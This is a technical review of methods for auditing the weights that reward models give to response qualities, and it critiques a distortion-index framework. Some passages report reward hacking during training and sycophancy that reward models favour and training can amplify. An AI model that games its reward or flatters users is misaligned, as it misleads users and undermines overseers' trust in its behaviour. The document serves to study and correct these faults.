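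The software library *reward-lens* extracts its directions at the last layer by default. On Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a model from 2024, its curves for six concepts are almost perfectly straight. A linear final step would produce a nearly straight line for any direction, even a random one, though the paper takes the straightness as a strong sign that the model represents each concept linearly. Each slope is also about 2.9 times the cosine between the concept's direction and u, as the algebra predicts.

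The score rises along both the "confidence" direction (a slope of 0.77 per unit) and the "hedging" direction (0.71), although the two qualities are near opposites. This is probably because both sets of positive examples were better than their counterparts in some other way. When the library compared confident and hedged versions of the same content, Skywork scored the hedged ones higher, by 2.08 standard deviations of the paired differences, but that figure comes from only two pairs.

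Adding the direction at an earlier layer is a better test because the later layers then process the change much as they would a change in the text. The reward can vary nonlinearly with the amount added, and the result can disagree with the black-box estimate.

### Removing a direction

Instead of adding a concept, Fein and colleagues subtract it:

new h = h − (v·h) v

If v carries the reward model's response to length, the weight on length should shrink after this step. In a test on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, removing a length direction derived from answers to school mathematics problems reduced the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 for an older model based on DeBERTa. The direction therefore captured something that this model also used well beyond mathematics. Across five models, removing the direction lowered average accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

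Agreement with the user was much harder to isolate. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred that answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this by removing a direction without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other problem. A slope along that direction would mix the weight on sycophancy with the weight on correct agreement. For sycophancy, one of the qualities auditors most want to measure, comparing a pair of responses to a user who is plainly wrong is more helpful than examining the internals.

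### Contributions and effects

Some researchers try to use a model's components, instead of directions, to estimate how it weights different qualities. Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to a running total. The final step is linear, so the reward is the sum of the blocks' contributions, apart from a normalisation step. The largest contributions look like the causes of the score.

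*reward-lens* compares these contributions with the effects of activation patching. The library replaces one block's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected response, reruns the model and records how the score changes. Across the 64 blocks, the rank correlation between the size of the contribution and the size of the effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Each average comes from three preference pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, while the paper's wider experiments used about 695 pairs per model. The six individual correlations range from −0.445 to 0.125.

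On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block made the largest contribution, at 5.6 points. Yet patching the late blocks with large contributions had almost no effect, while patching the first feed-forward block moved the score by 30.3 points. The paper attributes the late blocks' small effect to redundancy, meaning that other paths compensate when a late block changes. Other paths can't compensate for a change to the last block, since only normalisation and the linear step come after it.

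The patching procedure may account for much of the discrepancy. The library copies outputs position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the preferred response is the longer one, its final token stays unpatched. Patching the last block then can't change the score, because the score depends on that block only through the final token. Patching the first block splices pieces of one response into the other. The shift of 30.3 points is nearly five times the average gap between two responses in a helpfulness pair, which suggests that the splice garbled the text. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which uses patching to study how language models interpret code, cites earlier warnings that patching results depend on the choice of prompts, components and metrics.

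The experiment still suggests that an auditor shouldn't infer causes from contributions alone. A block's contribution is what it adds to the total, but its effect also depends on how it changes what later blocks add. Black-box estimates avoid this problem because they change the text and rerun the whole model. Three pairs on each of two models from 2024 are too few to establish how large the disagreement usually is. The method also requires a linear scoring step, which LLM judges that write out their verdicts don't have.

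### A reward model with visible weights

ArmoRM ought to be the easiest model to check, because it produces a set of weights for each prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes its 19 heads, each a linear function that predicts one kind of rating, such as truthfulness or code readability. A small gating network takes the prompt and produces 19 non-negative coefficients that add up to one. The researchers rejected fixed coefficients because they wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and much less when it asks for help with mathematics.

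Most of the heads' scores rose with verbosity, so the model subtracts a penalty before combining them:

R = Σ_k g_k(x) × (s_k − λ_k × s_verbosity)

Here s_k is the score from head k, g_k(x) is its coefficient for prompt x, and λ_k is the value that makes the adjusted score uncorrelated with verbosity in a reference dataset. Removing the correlation in that dataset does not necessarily bring the effective weight on length to zero.

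The documentation that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published with the model includes a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest final coefficients for that request are 0.199 on code complexity, −0.109 on verbosity and 0.079 on following instructions. The request has nothing to do with code, so the head labelled "code complexity" must be measuring something else.

Even accurate labels wouldn't turn these coefficients into effective weights, because a coefficient multiplies a head's score and one quality can move several heads. If c_k(x) is the final coefficient on head k, then

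r_i(x) = Σ_k c_k(x) × ∂s_k/∂q_i

Suppose that adding a relevant fact to an output raises its helpfulness and correctness scores by 0.10 each and its verbosity score by 0.05, and that the coefficients on these scores are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 respectively. The reward then rises by 0.02 + 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.025. Even an auditor who knows the coefficients has to make the edit and score the result to find the size of this change.

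ArmoRM's coefficients change with the prompt, so an average weight depends on the auditor's mix of prompts and may not apply to any particular prompt. *reward-lens* bypasses the gate by averaging the 19 heads into one direction, so the contributions and cosines it computes for ArmoRM describe a scoring rule that the model doesn't use.

### Do the heads measure what their labels say?

An informal audit in 2026 tested the heads one at a time and counted how often each gave the higher score to the response that people preferred. To pass, a head had to do this on at least 65% of pairs, with a positive effect size and a statistically significant difference. One of the 19 heads passed on 800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 17 passed on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench.

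The audit then used HelpSteer2, whose raters scored every response on five qualities. The comparisons included both ordinary pairs and targeted pairs, in which one rating differed by at least two points and the other four by at most one. The last column below shows how often the matching head identified the response with the higher rating on the targeted quality.

| Head | Anthropic pairs | HelpSteer2, ordinary pairs | HelpSteer2, targeted pairs |
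|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43% | 65% | 67% |
| Correctness | 45% | 64% | 65% |
| Coherence | 47% | 64% | 67% |
| Complexity | 38% | 61% | 86% |
| Verbosity | 39% | 58% | 95% |

The audit concluded that the heads were sound and that the Anthropic data was unsuitable for testing them, because several qualities vary at once in each pair. A simpler objection to the first two columns is that agreement with people's choices doesn't test a head's label, since a perfect verbosity head would favour the rejected response whenever people preferred the shorter one. The targeted pairs do test the labels, and they strongly support the one for verbosity. The result for complexity rests on only 35 pairs. Support for the other three labels is weak, and on the pairs that targeted helpfulness, another head scored 72%, higher than the helpfulness head.

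The audit also has faults. It counted 18 heads as passing on the ordinary HelpSteer2 pairs, although correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity all fell below its threshold. At least four of its labels, including "engagement" and "depth", don't appear in the developers' list of heads, so its results for heads outside the table are unsafe to use. The five heads in the table were trained on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five ratings, so HelpSteer2 is a fairly easy test for them.

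Most reward models have no labelled heads, but researchers can train a classifier to detect a quality from the hidden state. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for harmlessness and the five HelpSteer qualities, using a benchmark called MRMBench. One reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.6% accuracy on the easier version, against 75.2% for a baseline using the same language model. High accuracy shows that the hidden state encodes a quality, but the reward may not depend on it. If flattery moves h at right angles to u, a classifier can detect flattery perfectly even though flattery's effective weight is zero. Wang, Huo and colleagues also infer which qualities a score relies on from the distance between a response's hidden state and typical states for each quality. That distance doesn't involve u, so it can't measure an effective weight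 either.

### Checks to run before auditing a closed model

When a reward model's internals conflict with the result of a clean edit, the edit should take precedence, because an effective weight is by definition a response to a change in the text. *LIBERTy* (2026) likewise judges concept-based explanations of language models against the measured effects of changing a concept in a text. Internals are most useful for checking whether an edit was clean.

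ArmoRM is convenient for this because both responses in a counterfactual pair share a prompt, so the coefficients stay the same and the change in reward is exactly the sum of the heads' contributions to it. If an edit meant to add politeness raises the reward mainly through the correctness head, the auditor should check whether the rewrites also added facts. The estimated weight on safety should also be larger on prompts where the gate gives the safety head a larger coefficient.

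On other open models, the auditor can measure how far each set of edits moves a middle layer's hidden state along the directions for other qualities. For example, added compliments that also move the state along the length direction need rewriting or a correction. The auditor can then remove the length direction, as Fein and colleagues did, and repeat the black-box experiment on new prompts. The estimated weight on length should shrink, while the other weights should stay roughly the same. The experiment must not reuse the examples that define the direction, or the two results will share the same errors.

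The auditor should also test the method on an open model under the closed model's restrictions. If the closed model returns only verdicts, the auditor can use the Bradley-Terry formula to sample verdicts from the open model's scores, estimate the ratios between weights from the verdicts alone, and compare them with the ratios estimated from the full scores. If the full scores give a ratio of 0.6 between the weights on flattery and accuracy, the verdicts should give the same ratio within the margin of error. If they don't, the experiment needs more pairs or a different analysis before the auditor runs it on the closed model.

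These rehearsals test the edits and the statistics, but a closed judge may still respond differently to the same mistakes by the rewriter. An open LLM judge given the closed judge's instructions and response format is therefore a closer stand-in than a reward model with a scoring head, though its internals are harder to interpret. If the same edited pairs are used on both judges, any fault found in the open one is directly relevant to the closed one.

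## Ranking weaknesses by comparing the reward's weights with people's

A large effective weight is a weakness only if it exceeds the weight people give that quality. Numbered lists can make instructions easier to follow, so a higher reward for them may be justified. An auditor therefore also has to estimate the principal's weights, w_i. Wang and Huang suggest doing this by expert scoring or by eliciting people's preferences.

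### Estimating what people value

Surveys are cheap to run, but their answers are hard to turn into weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated the importance of several attributes of AI responses from 0 to 100, and then scored 29,347 responses from 21 language models. The average importance ratings were 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 86.8 for fluency. These averages don't show how much fluency anyone would give up to avoid a factual error.

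People's stated priorities also did little to predict which measurable features they rewarded. Chen and colleagues chose a text feature to represent each attribute, such as the density of names and numbers for factuality. Participants who rated an attribute as more important did not, on average, give detectably more weight to its feature. They did favour responses from models that other participants had perceived as strong on the attribute, so the stated priorities were informative, but an auditor couldn't translate them into weights on countable features. Length had the strongest association with participants' scores, although the survey hadn't covered it. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

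Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores. An auditor who has to rely on a survey should therefore ask how many extra words people would read to avoid one error, rather than how much they value concision.

A better method is to have people choose between the same counterfactual pairs that the reward model scored. Both sets of weights then refer to the same changes in the same units, and if an edit meant to add length also adds facts, it affects both sets. The logistic regression used for LLM judges also works for people's choices, and again gives only the ratios between weights. Experts are still needed to judge qualities that ordinary users can't, such as the accuracy of a legal answer.

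People's choices also show that the weight they give a quality depends on its starting level. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) fitted a choice model to 115,396 votes on Arena, a website where users compare anonymous responses. A language model rated each response's accuracy from 0 to 10. With style and model held fixed, the average user picked a response rated 10 over one rated 7 only 57% of the time, but picked a 7 over a 3 73% of the time. Each point of accuracy raised the log odds of being picked by about 0.10 near the top of the scale and 0.25 further down. One standard deviation of extra length raised them by 0.39, more than the step from 7 to 10. If an auditor measures the reward model's weight on accuracy using badly wrong answers and people's weight using minor slips, the two estimates will differ even if the reward model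 matches people perfectly.

These votes compare unedited responses, so the figure for length may include the value of the extra content. Errors in the accuracy ratings probably also shrink the estimated weight on accuracy.

### Whose preferences count

An average over people can hide opposite tastes. In the Arena data, a response with a table beat an otherwise identical one 54% of the time for a user with average tastes, yet 42% of users preferred the version without it. A reward model with a small positive weight on tables would match the average user but be wrong for those 42%. Similarly, 46% of users disliked emoji. Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy, although a model in which 10% mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data about as well.

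Reward models can also match some groups' views more closely than others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared how seven open reward models scored answers to opinion-survey questions with how 60 demographic groups had answered them. Ranking the groups by how well each model agreed with them gave similar orders across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models agreed best with people from the American South with less formal education. The study covered opinions, not weights on qualities such as length, but how closely a reward model's weights match people's could likewise depend on which group an auditor recruits raters from.

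One remedy is to estimate w_i separately for each group that the system serves and report any quality that the groups weight differently. Estimating it for each person is much harder. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how people weighted length and several other features. But most people had only about six conversations, so weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02 with those from the other half.

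People's choices may also conflict with their interests, most obviously when they prefer flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives. Participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again, although its validation risked eroding their judgement. But Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no preference for greater sycophancy among 1,500 participants who received AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. People may want validation more in a quarrel than in an economic choice, so a single weight on flattery may not apply to both.

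If the principal decides that flattery deserves less weight than users give it in their choices, that is a judgement about what the system is for. The auditor should record it as a judgement and report the ranking under both sets of weights.

### Comparing models and people on five qualities

Bharadwaj and colleagues directly compared preference models with people on five qualities that language models tend to overdo: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each quality, they took 100 queries and used double rewriting to produce a pair of responses to each, one with more of the quality than the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the human label. Paid annotators in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four of the qualities. The researchers judged vagueness themselves, because most of those queries were about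 research on language processing.

They tested four open reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the amount of a quality correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

An audit of the reward models alone would have listed structure as their worst fault and jargon as no fault at all. The models preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and the gap between models and people was smaller for structure than for any other quality. The models chose the longer response 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the models rejected it slightly more often than they chose it, but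 still chose it far more often than people did.

The LLM judges preferred the more sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did.

The pairs for structure may be flawed. The published instruction for making a response less structured is identical to the one for removing agreement with the user. This may be a copying error in the appendix, but if the researchers used that instruction, the pairs differed in more than structure.

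The 39.4% figure also overstates the models' faults, because the human labels were noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote. The average was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3, or 75%, and slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. The majority label is therefore weak evidence of which response was better in any one of these pairs, and even a perfect reward model would often disagree with it. The overall shares are more reliable because they average over about 100 pairs, so comparing a reward model's overall weight with people's is safer than counting disagreements pair by pair.

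Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models. They searched the models' training data for pairs in which neither response had a given quality, had GPT-4o add the quality to the rejected response, and trained the models to keep preferring the other response. They used 500 to 1,000 new pairs for each quality. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

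| Quality | Change in how often models preferred more of it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

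Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark, hardly changed. But the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The new pairs trained the models to lower a response's score for each quality. This was a mistake for structure and sycophancy, because the models already gave them no more weight than people did. Developers should apply this repair only to qualities that the reward model overvalues, and then measure all the weights again.

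### Wang and Huang's model of effort

Wang and Huang try to predict which qualities a policy will overdo or neglect. They adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards tasks their employer can measure.

In Wang and Huang's version, a policy divides a fixed budget of effort B among N qualities. Spending effort e_i on quality i produces an amount g_i(e_i) of it, with diminishing returns. The ideal division maximises

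w_1 g_1(e_1) + w_2 g_2(e_2) + … + w_N g_N(e_N), subject to e_1 + e_2 + … + e_N ≤ B

The policy solves the same problem, but with its behavioural weights, λ r_i + (1 − λ) w_i, instead of the principal's. Wang and Huang assume only that a language model behaves as if it budgets effort, and they suggest testing this assumption with a consistency condition that economists apply to consumers' choices.

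The distortion index is the behavioural weight divided by the principal's weight:

- D_i = λ r_i / w_i + (1 − λ) for a quality that the evaluation covers
- D_i = 1 − λ for a quality that it misses

Wang and Huang prove that the policy's division of effort differs from the ideal, and that the policy never gives a missed quality more than its ideal share. They then add a corollary for the case in which all qualities have the same production function g:

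- (a) If D_i is greater than D_j, the policy puts more effort into i than into j.
- (b) If D_i is above 1, which happens exactly when r_i is greater than w_i, the policy puts more than the ideal effort into i.
- (c) If D_i is below 1, it puts in less than the ideal effort.
- (d) Missed qualities have the lowest index and suffer the worst neglect.

Their assessment procedure has seven steps:

1. List the quality dimensions.
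2. Estimate the principal's weights.
3. Compute the reward model's effective weights, by gradients or by perturbation.
4. Compute D_i for each dimension.
5. Rank the dimensions, treating a high D_i as a risk of over-investment and a low one as a risk of under-investment.
6. Add monitoring or adjust the reward model for the risky dimensions.
7. Consider whether the system is capable enough to start degrading its own evaluation.

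The last step depends on a conjecture that Wang and Huang have not proved, about a capability threshold that nobody knows how to locate. The fourth and fifth steps depend on parts (a), (b) and (c) of the corollary, which are wrong as stated.

### A case where the index fails

Suppose people value clear layout, accuracy and admissions of uncertainty equally, with a weight of 1 on each. The reward model has weights of 3 on layout, 1.5 on accuracy and 0 on admissions of uncertainty. Let λ be 0.5, the budget be 3, and g(e) = 2√e for all three qualities.

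With this g, one more unit of effort on quality i yields about 1/√e_i more of it. The policy does best when the behavioural weight divided by √e_i is the same for every quality, since otherwise it could gain by moving effort from one to another. The effort on each quality is therefore proportional to the square of its behavioural weight. The squares are 4, 1.5625 and 0.25, which sum to 5.8125, so layout gets 3 × 4/5.8125 = 2.06 units of effort.

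| | Layout | Accuracy | Admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective weight | 3 | 1.5 | none |
| Behavioural weight | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Distortion index | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Ideal effort | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy's effort | 2.06 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The policy puts 19% less effort into accuracy than the ideal, even though part (b) predicts too much effort because accuracy's index is 1.25. The reward model overvalues accuracy, but it overvalues layout more, and with a fixed budget the extra effort on layout leaves less for accuracy. The total value to people falls from 6 to about 5.4.

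The conditions for the two optimal divisions of effort give the correct threshold. Let g_i′(e) be the extra amount of quality i produced by one more unit of effort. Then

- for the policy, behavioural weight on i × g_i′(policy's effort) = μ_policy
- for the ideal, w_i × g_i′(ideal effort) = μ_ideal

Each μ is a budget multiplier, the value of one more unit of budget, and is the same for every quality. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

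D_i × g_i′(policy's effort) / g_i′(ideal effort) = μ_policy / μ_ideal

Because returns diminish, the policy exceeds the ideal effort exactly when D_i is greater than μ_policy / μ_ideal. Here μ_ideal is 1 and μ_policy is √(5.8125/3), or about 1.39, so layout is above the threshold and accuracy is below it. Wang and Huang overlook in their proof that the two multipliers can differ.

Part (a) fails for another reason. Suppose people give accuracy a weight of 4 and layout a weight of 1, while the reward model's weights are 4 and 3. With λ at 0.5, the behavioural weights are 4 and 2, so D is 1 for accuracy and 2 for layout. Part (a) predicts more effort on layout, but the policy puts four times as much into accuracy, because effort depends on the behavioural weight rather than on D. With a budget of 17, the ideal is 16 units on accuracy and 1 on layout, but the policy puts in 13.6 and 3.4. Layout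 therefore gets 3.4 times its ideal effort, and accuracy gets 0.85 times. The index ranks effort relative to the ideal, which is what an auditor wants to know, but it doesn't rank effort itself unless all the principal's weights are equal.

### The scale of the reward and the value of λ

A threshold of 1 could not work in any case, because the size of D_i depends on the scale of the reward, which is arbitrary as long as β changes with it. In the example above, multiplying every score by ten would raise the index for layout from 2 to 15.5 and for accuracy from 1.25 to 8. Dividing every score by ten would lower them to 0.65 and 0.58. All three qualities would then have an index below 1, so part (c) would predict too little effort on everything, which is impossible when the policy spends its whole budget. In the model, layout gets 1.26 units, 26% more than the ideal, despite an index of 0.65.

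Changing λ can exactly offset a change of scale. With effective weights of 30 and 15 and λ at 1/11, the three behavioural weights are 3.64, 2.27 and 0.91, each 1.82 times its value in the table. Effort depends only on the ratios between these weights, so the policy behaves as before, even though each D_i is 1.82 times larger. An auditor therefore can't infer λ from the policy's behaviour without first fixing the scale of R relative to the principal's weights.

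With g(e) = 2√e, dividing each index by the true threshold would make 1 the cut-off again. The indices become 1.44, 0.90 and 0.36, and squaring each one gives the policy's effort as a multiple of the ideal. But the threshold depends on the production functions, which nobody knows for a real language model.

Wang and Huang define λ operationally, by comparing the policy's behavior under evaluation with its behavior otherwise. That requires a trained policy, so the auditor can't calculate a value for D_i before training. An estimate of λ from an earlier policy may not apply to the new one. *SimHack* (2026) finds that the same starting policy can begin reward hacking at very different times under different training recipes, and that a policy that hacks more often before training can take longer to reach the point where it hacks most of the time. It treats hacking as a process that develops during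 training, not as a fixed property of the initial policy. λ probably also differs between qualities, since a policy may have fully adopted its developers' aims on safety but not on concision.

For qualities that the evaluation covers, D_i rises with r_i/w_i whatever the value of λ, so ranking by r_i/w_i gives the same order as ranking by D_i and doesn't require knowing λ. Multiplying every r_i by ten doesn't change that order. The units of each quality don't matter either, because measuring length in hundreds of words instead of single words multiplies r_i and w_i by the same amount.

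### What the model still supports

If no effective weight or principal's weight is negative, the quality with the lowest r_i/w_i gets too little effort and the one with the highest gets too much. The policy and the ideal use the same total effort, so the threshold between too little and too much must lie between the two extremes. This holds even if some qualities are harder to produce than others. For the qualities in between, r_i/w_i alone can't show whether they get too little effort or too much.

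The full ranking is slightly less reliable. When production functions are powers of effort with the same exponent, as in both cases above, ranking qualities by r_i/w_i also ranks them by the ratio of actual to ideal effort. If returns diminish at different rates, the ranking can put two overproduced qualities in the wrong order.

The result for missed qualities also still holds. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents an older model with a harsher result. Under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective indefinitely drives overall value arbitrarily low. Wang and Huang's policy, by contrast, still gives some weight to missed qualities as long as λ is below 1, and effort spent on one quality may also improve another. For example, more careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

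Wang and Huang expect evaluations to miss more qualities as AI systems gain tools. They assume at least one quality for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. If half the pairs interact, ten tools bring at least 33 qualities and twenty bring at least 115. If each quality costs at least a fixed amount to evaluate, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities evaluated falls towards zero.

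A single reward model that scores the whole outcome might respond to many of these interactions even if nobody designed a check for each. Wang and Huang count a single score as one evaluated dimension. Their index would then have only one effective weight, yet they use it to compare several qualities that contribute to the same score. For an audit, it makes more sense to count a quality as missed when its effective weight is negligible, which an equivalence test can establish.

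The weakest assumption is probably the fixed budget. An answer can become more polite without becoming less accurate, and adding bullet points takes a language model almost no effort. The budget is more realistic where improving one quality means giving up some of another, as when a response has a word limit or a coding agent can either test its work or finish sooner. In other cases, a quality with a low r_i/w_i may still improve during training, but by less than people would like.

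### Qualities that people dislike

Wang and Huang assume that every r_i and w_i is positive, but many suspected faults of reward models involve qualities that people want less of. Suppose people give flattery a weight of −0.1 and the reward model gives it 0.3. With λ at 0.5, the behavioural weight is 0.1, so the policy flatters when it ideally wouldn't. But the index is 0.1/(−0.1) = −1, which would put flattery at the bottom of the ranking, among the neglected qualities. If people were indifferent to flattery, the index would be undefined, because its denominator would be zero.

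The ratio r_i/w_i can also mislead when both weights are negative. If people give padding a weight of −0.2 and the reward model gives it −0.4, the ratio is 2. The reward model penalises padding more than people would, so it would be wrong to read this ratio as a sign of too much padding.

Replacing a disliked quality with its opposite, such as padding with concision, makes w_i positive but may make r_i negative. Part (d) of the corollary can then fail, because training on a reward that penalises something people want is worse than training on one that ignores it. For example, if people give concision a weight of 1 and the reward model gives it −0.5, D is 0.25 when λ is 0.5, which is lower than the 0.5 for a quality that the evaluation misses.

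An auditor should therefore check the signs before calculating any ratio:

| Reward model's weight | People's weight | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative or zero | More of a quality that people don't want |
| Negative | Positive | Less of a quality that people want |
| Zero | Positive | Neglect |
| Positive | Positive | Depends on how r_i/w_i compares with other qualities |
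| Negative | Negative | Depends on which penalises it more, relative to other qualities |

### Another index with the same name

The *reward-lens* library attributes its "distortion index" to Wang and Huang's framework but uses a different formula. A user supplies a list of qualities and a set of test pairs, each labelled with the qualities it tests. The library rescales the reward differences on these pairs so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. It treats each result c as how well that pair covers its qualities, and combines them:

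coverage of quality d = 1 − (1 − c_1)(1 − c_2)…, taken over all pairs that test d

distortion of d = 1 − coverage of d / highest coverage of any quality

This index doesn't include the principal's weights or λ. A high value means a quality is neglected, whereas in Wang and Huang's index it means the quality is overvalued, so an auditor who confused the two indices would add monitoring in the wrong places.

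The *reward-lens* index also depends on how many tests someone wrote. One pair with c = 0.5 gives a coverage of 0.5, and a second just like it raises the coverage to 0.75, although the reward model hasn't changed. If nobody wrote a test for honesty, honesty gets a distortion of 1 however heavily the reward model weights it. The index can identify gaps in a set of tests, but it can't show that a reward model overvalues anything, because it uses no data on what people value.

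### A corrected procedure

The following steps keep Wang and Huang's comparison but drop the threshold of 1 and the need to know λ:

1. List qualities that an editor can change separately, including any that a search of the reward model's preferences has found. For agents, include qualities that depend on using several tools together.
2. Decide whose preferences count, and record any quality whose weight the principal will set by judgement.
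3. Write counterfactual pairs, and collect both the reward model's scores and people's choices on them. Start both from responses like those of the policy about to be trained.
4. Estimate r_i and w_i, with margins of error, and sort the qualities by the signs of the two weights.
5. Choose a reference quality to which both the reward model and people give a clearly positive weight. Accuracy is often suitable.
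6. Divide every r_i by the reward model's weight on the reference quality, and every w_i by people's weight on it. Compare the two results for each quality.
7. Repeat the comparison for each important group of users and each type of prompt.
8. Adjust the reward model only for qualities with a clear discrepancy, then measure all of them again.

The sixth step is to express the reward's weights and people's weights as exchange rates against the same quality, which removes the arbitrary scale of each set. The table shows an invented audit that uses accuracy as the reference quality. Its last two columns show how many avoided factual errors each quality is worth.

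| Quality | r_i | w_i | Worth to the reward model | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, per error avoided | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear layout | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Relevant detail, per 100 words | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Admitting uncertainty | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Flattery, per compliment | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.05 |

Two improvements in layout would more than offset one more factual error in the reward model's score, since 2 × 0.6 is more than 1. For people, it would take more than five. This comparison doesn't depend on λ, a fixed budget or any production function, and it works for flattery as well as for qualities that people like. The result does depend on which quality is used as the reference. Relevant detail has the same weight of 0.2 in both columns of raw estimates, but the reward model still overvalues it relative to accuracy.

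The effort model also predicts that the policy will neglect admissions of uncertainty, which have the lowest r_i/w_i of the qualities people want. Layout has the highest, at 1.5, but the policy may not overdo it, because effort that goes into flattery leaves less for everything else. The auditor would monitor flattery and admissions of uncertainty first, then layout. Accuracy needs monitoring too, because its r_i/w_i is only 0.5 and every other quality the reward model favours can draw effort away from it.

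## Whether estimated weights predict what training does

Effective weights alone aren't enough to predict how much training will change a quality. The change also depends on how much the quality varies among the starting policy's responses and which other qualities it varies with.

### The covariance result

Under light training, the average of a quality shifts by roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Shapira and colleagues derive this approximation from an exact result for any quality q_i and a single prompt:

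change in average q_i = Cov(q_i, exp(R/β)) / average of exp(R/β)

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's responses. When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, exp(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β, which gives Cov(q_i, R)/β. If the reward is a weighted sum of qualities, this covariance is itself a sum:

Cov(q_i, R) = r_1 Cov(q_i, q_1) + r_2 Cov(q_i, q_2) + …

Writing this for every quality at once gives

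change in average qualities ≈ (1/β) S r

Here r is the list of effective weights and S is the covariance matrix of the qualities in the starting policy's responses. An appendix to *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that the equation is exact at any β if the reward is linear and the qualities follow a normal distribution.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 for each factual error avoided and 0.2 for each bullet point. Among a policy's responses to a typical prompt, errors avoided have a variance of 0.1 and bullet points a variance of 4. If β is 1 and the two qualities are uncorrelated, training prevents 0.1 errors per response and adds 0.8 bullet points. Bullet points change eight times as much as errors avoided, despite having a fifth of the weight. Measured in standard deviations, the changes are closer (0.32 for errors avoided and 0.40 for bullet points), but bullet points still change more.

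Correlation can change the result again:

| Correlation between errors avoided and bullet points | Change in errors avoided | Change in bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| −0.9 | −0.01 | 0.23 |

In the last row, responses with more bullet points nearly always contain more errors, and training makes the policy slightly less accurate even though accuracy has by far the larger weight. A ranking based only on r_i and w_i, such as the distortion index, can't predict this drop because it leaves out S.

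A quality's covariance with the reward is enough to forecast the first stage of training, whatever causes that covariance. A developer needs the weights to predict the effect of changing the reward or training a different policy on it.

### When training is strong

The approximation uses average rewards, whereas the exact formula gives extra influence to the highest ones. Suppose half of a policy's responses agree with a user's false belief and half correct it. All the corrections score 0. Of the agreeing responses, 95% score −0.5 and 5% are so persuasive that they score 3. Agreement scores 0.33 less than correction on average, and light training (β = 10) lowers its share from 50% to 49%. With β = 1, the share instead rises to 61%, because the few persuasive responses outweigh the rest. Auditors should therefore check the highest-scoring responses with each quality as well as its average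 weight.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the direction of a reward gap predicts behaviour. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with open reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

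They then had another model answer the same prompts and kept the highest-scoring of N responses (best-of-N sampling). As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This is partly true by construction, since responses are selected by score. But it also shows that gaps measured on responses written to instructions carried over to responses that a different model wrote without such instructions, which perturbation experiments rely on.

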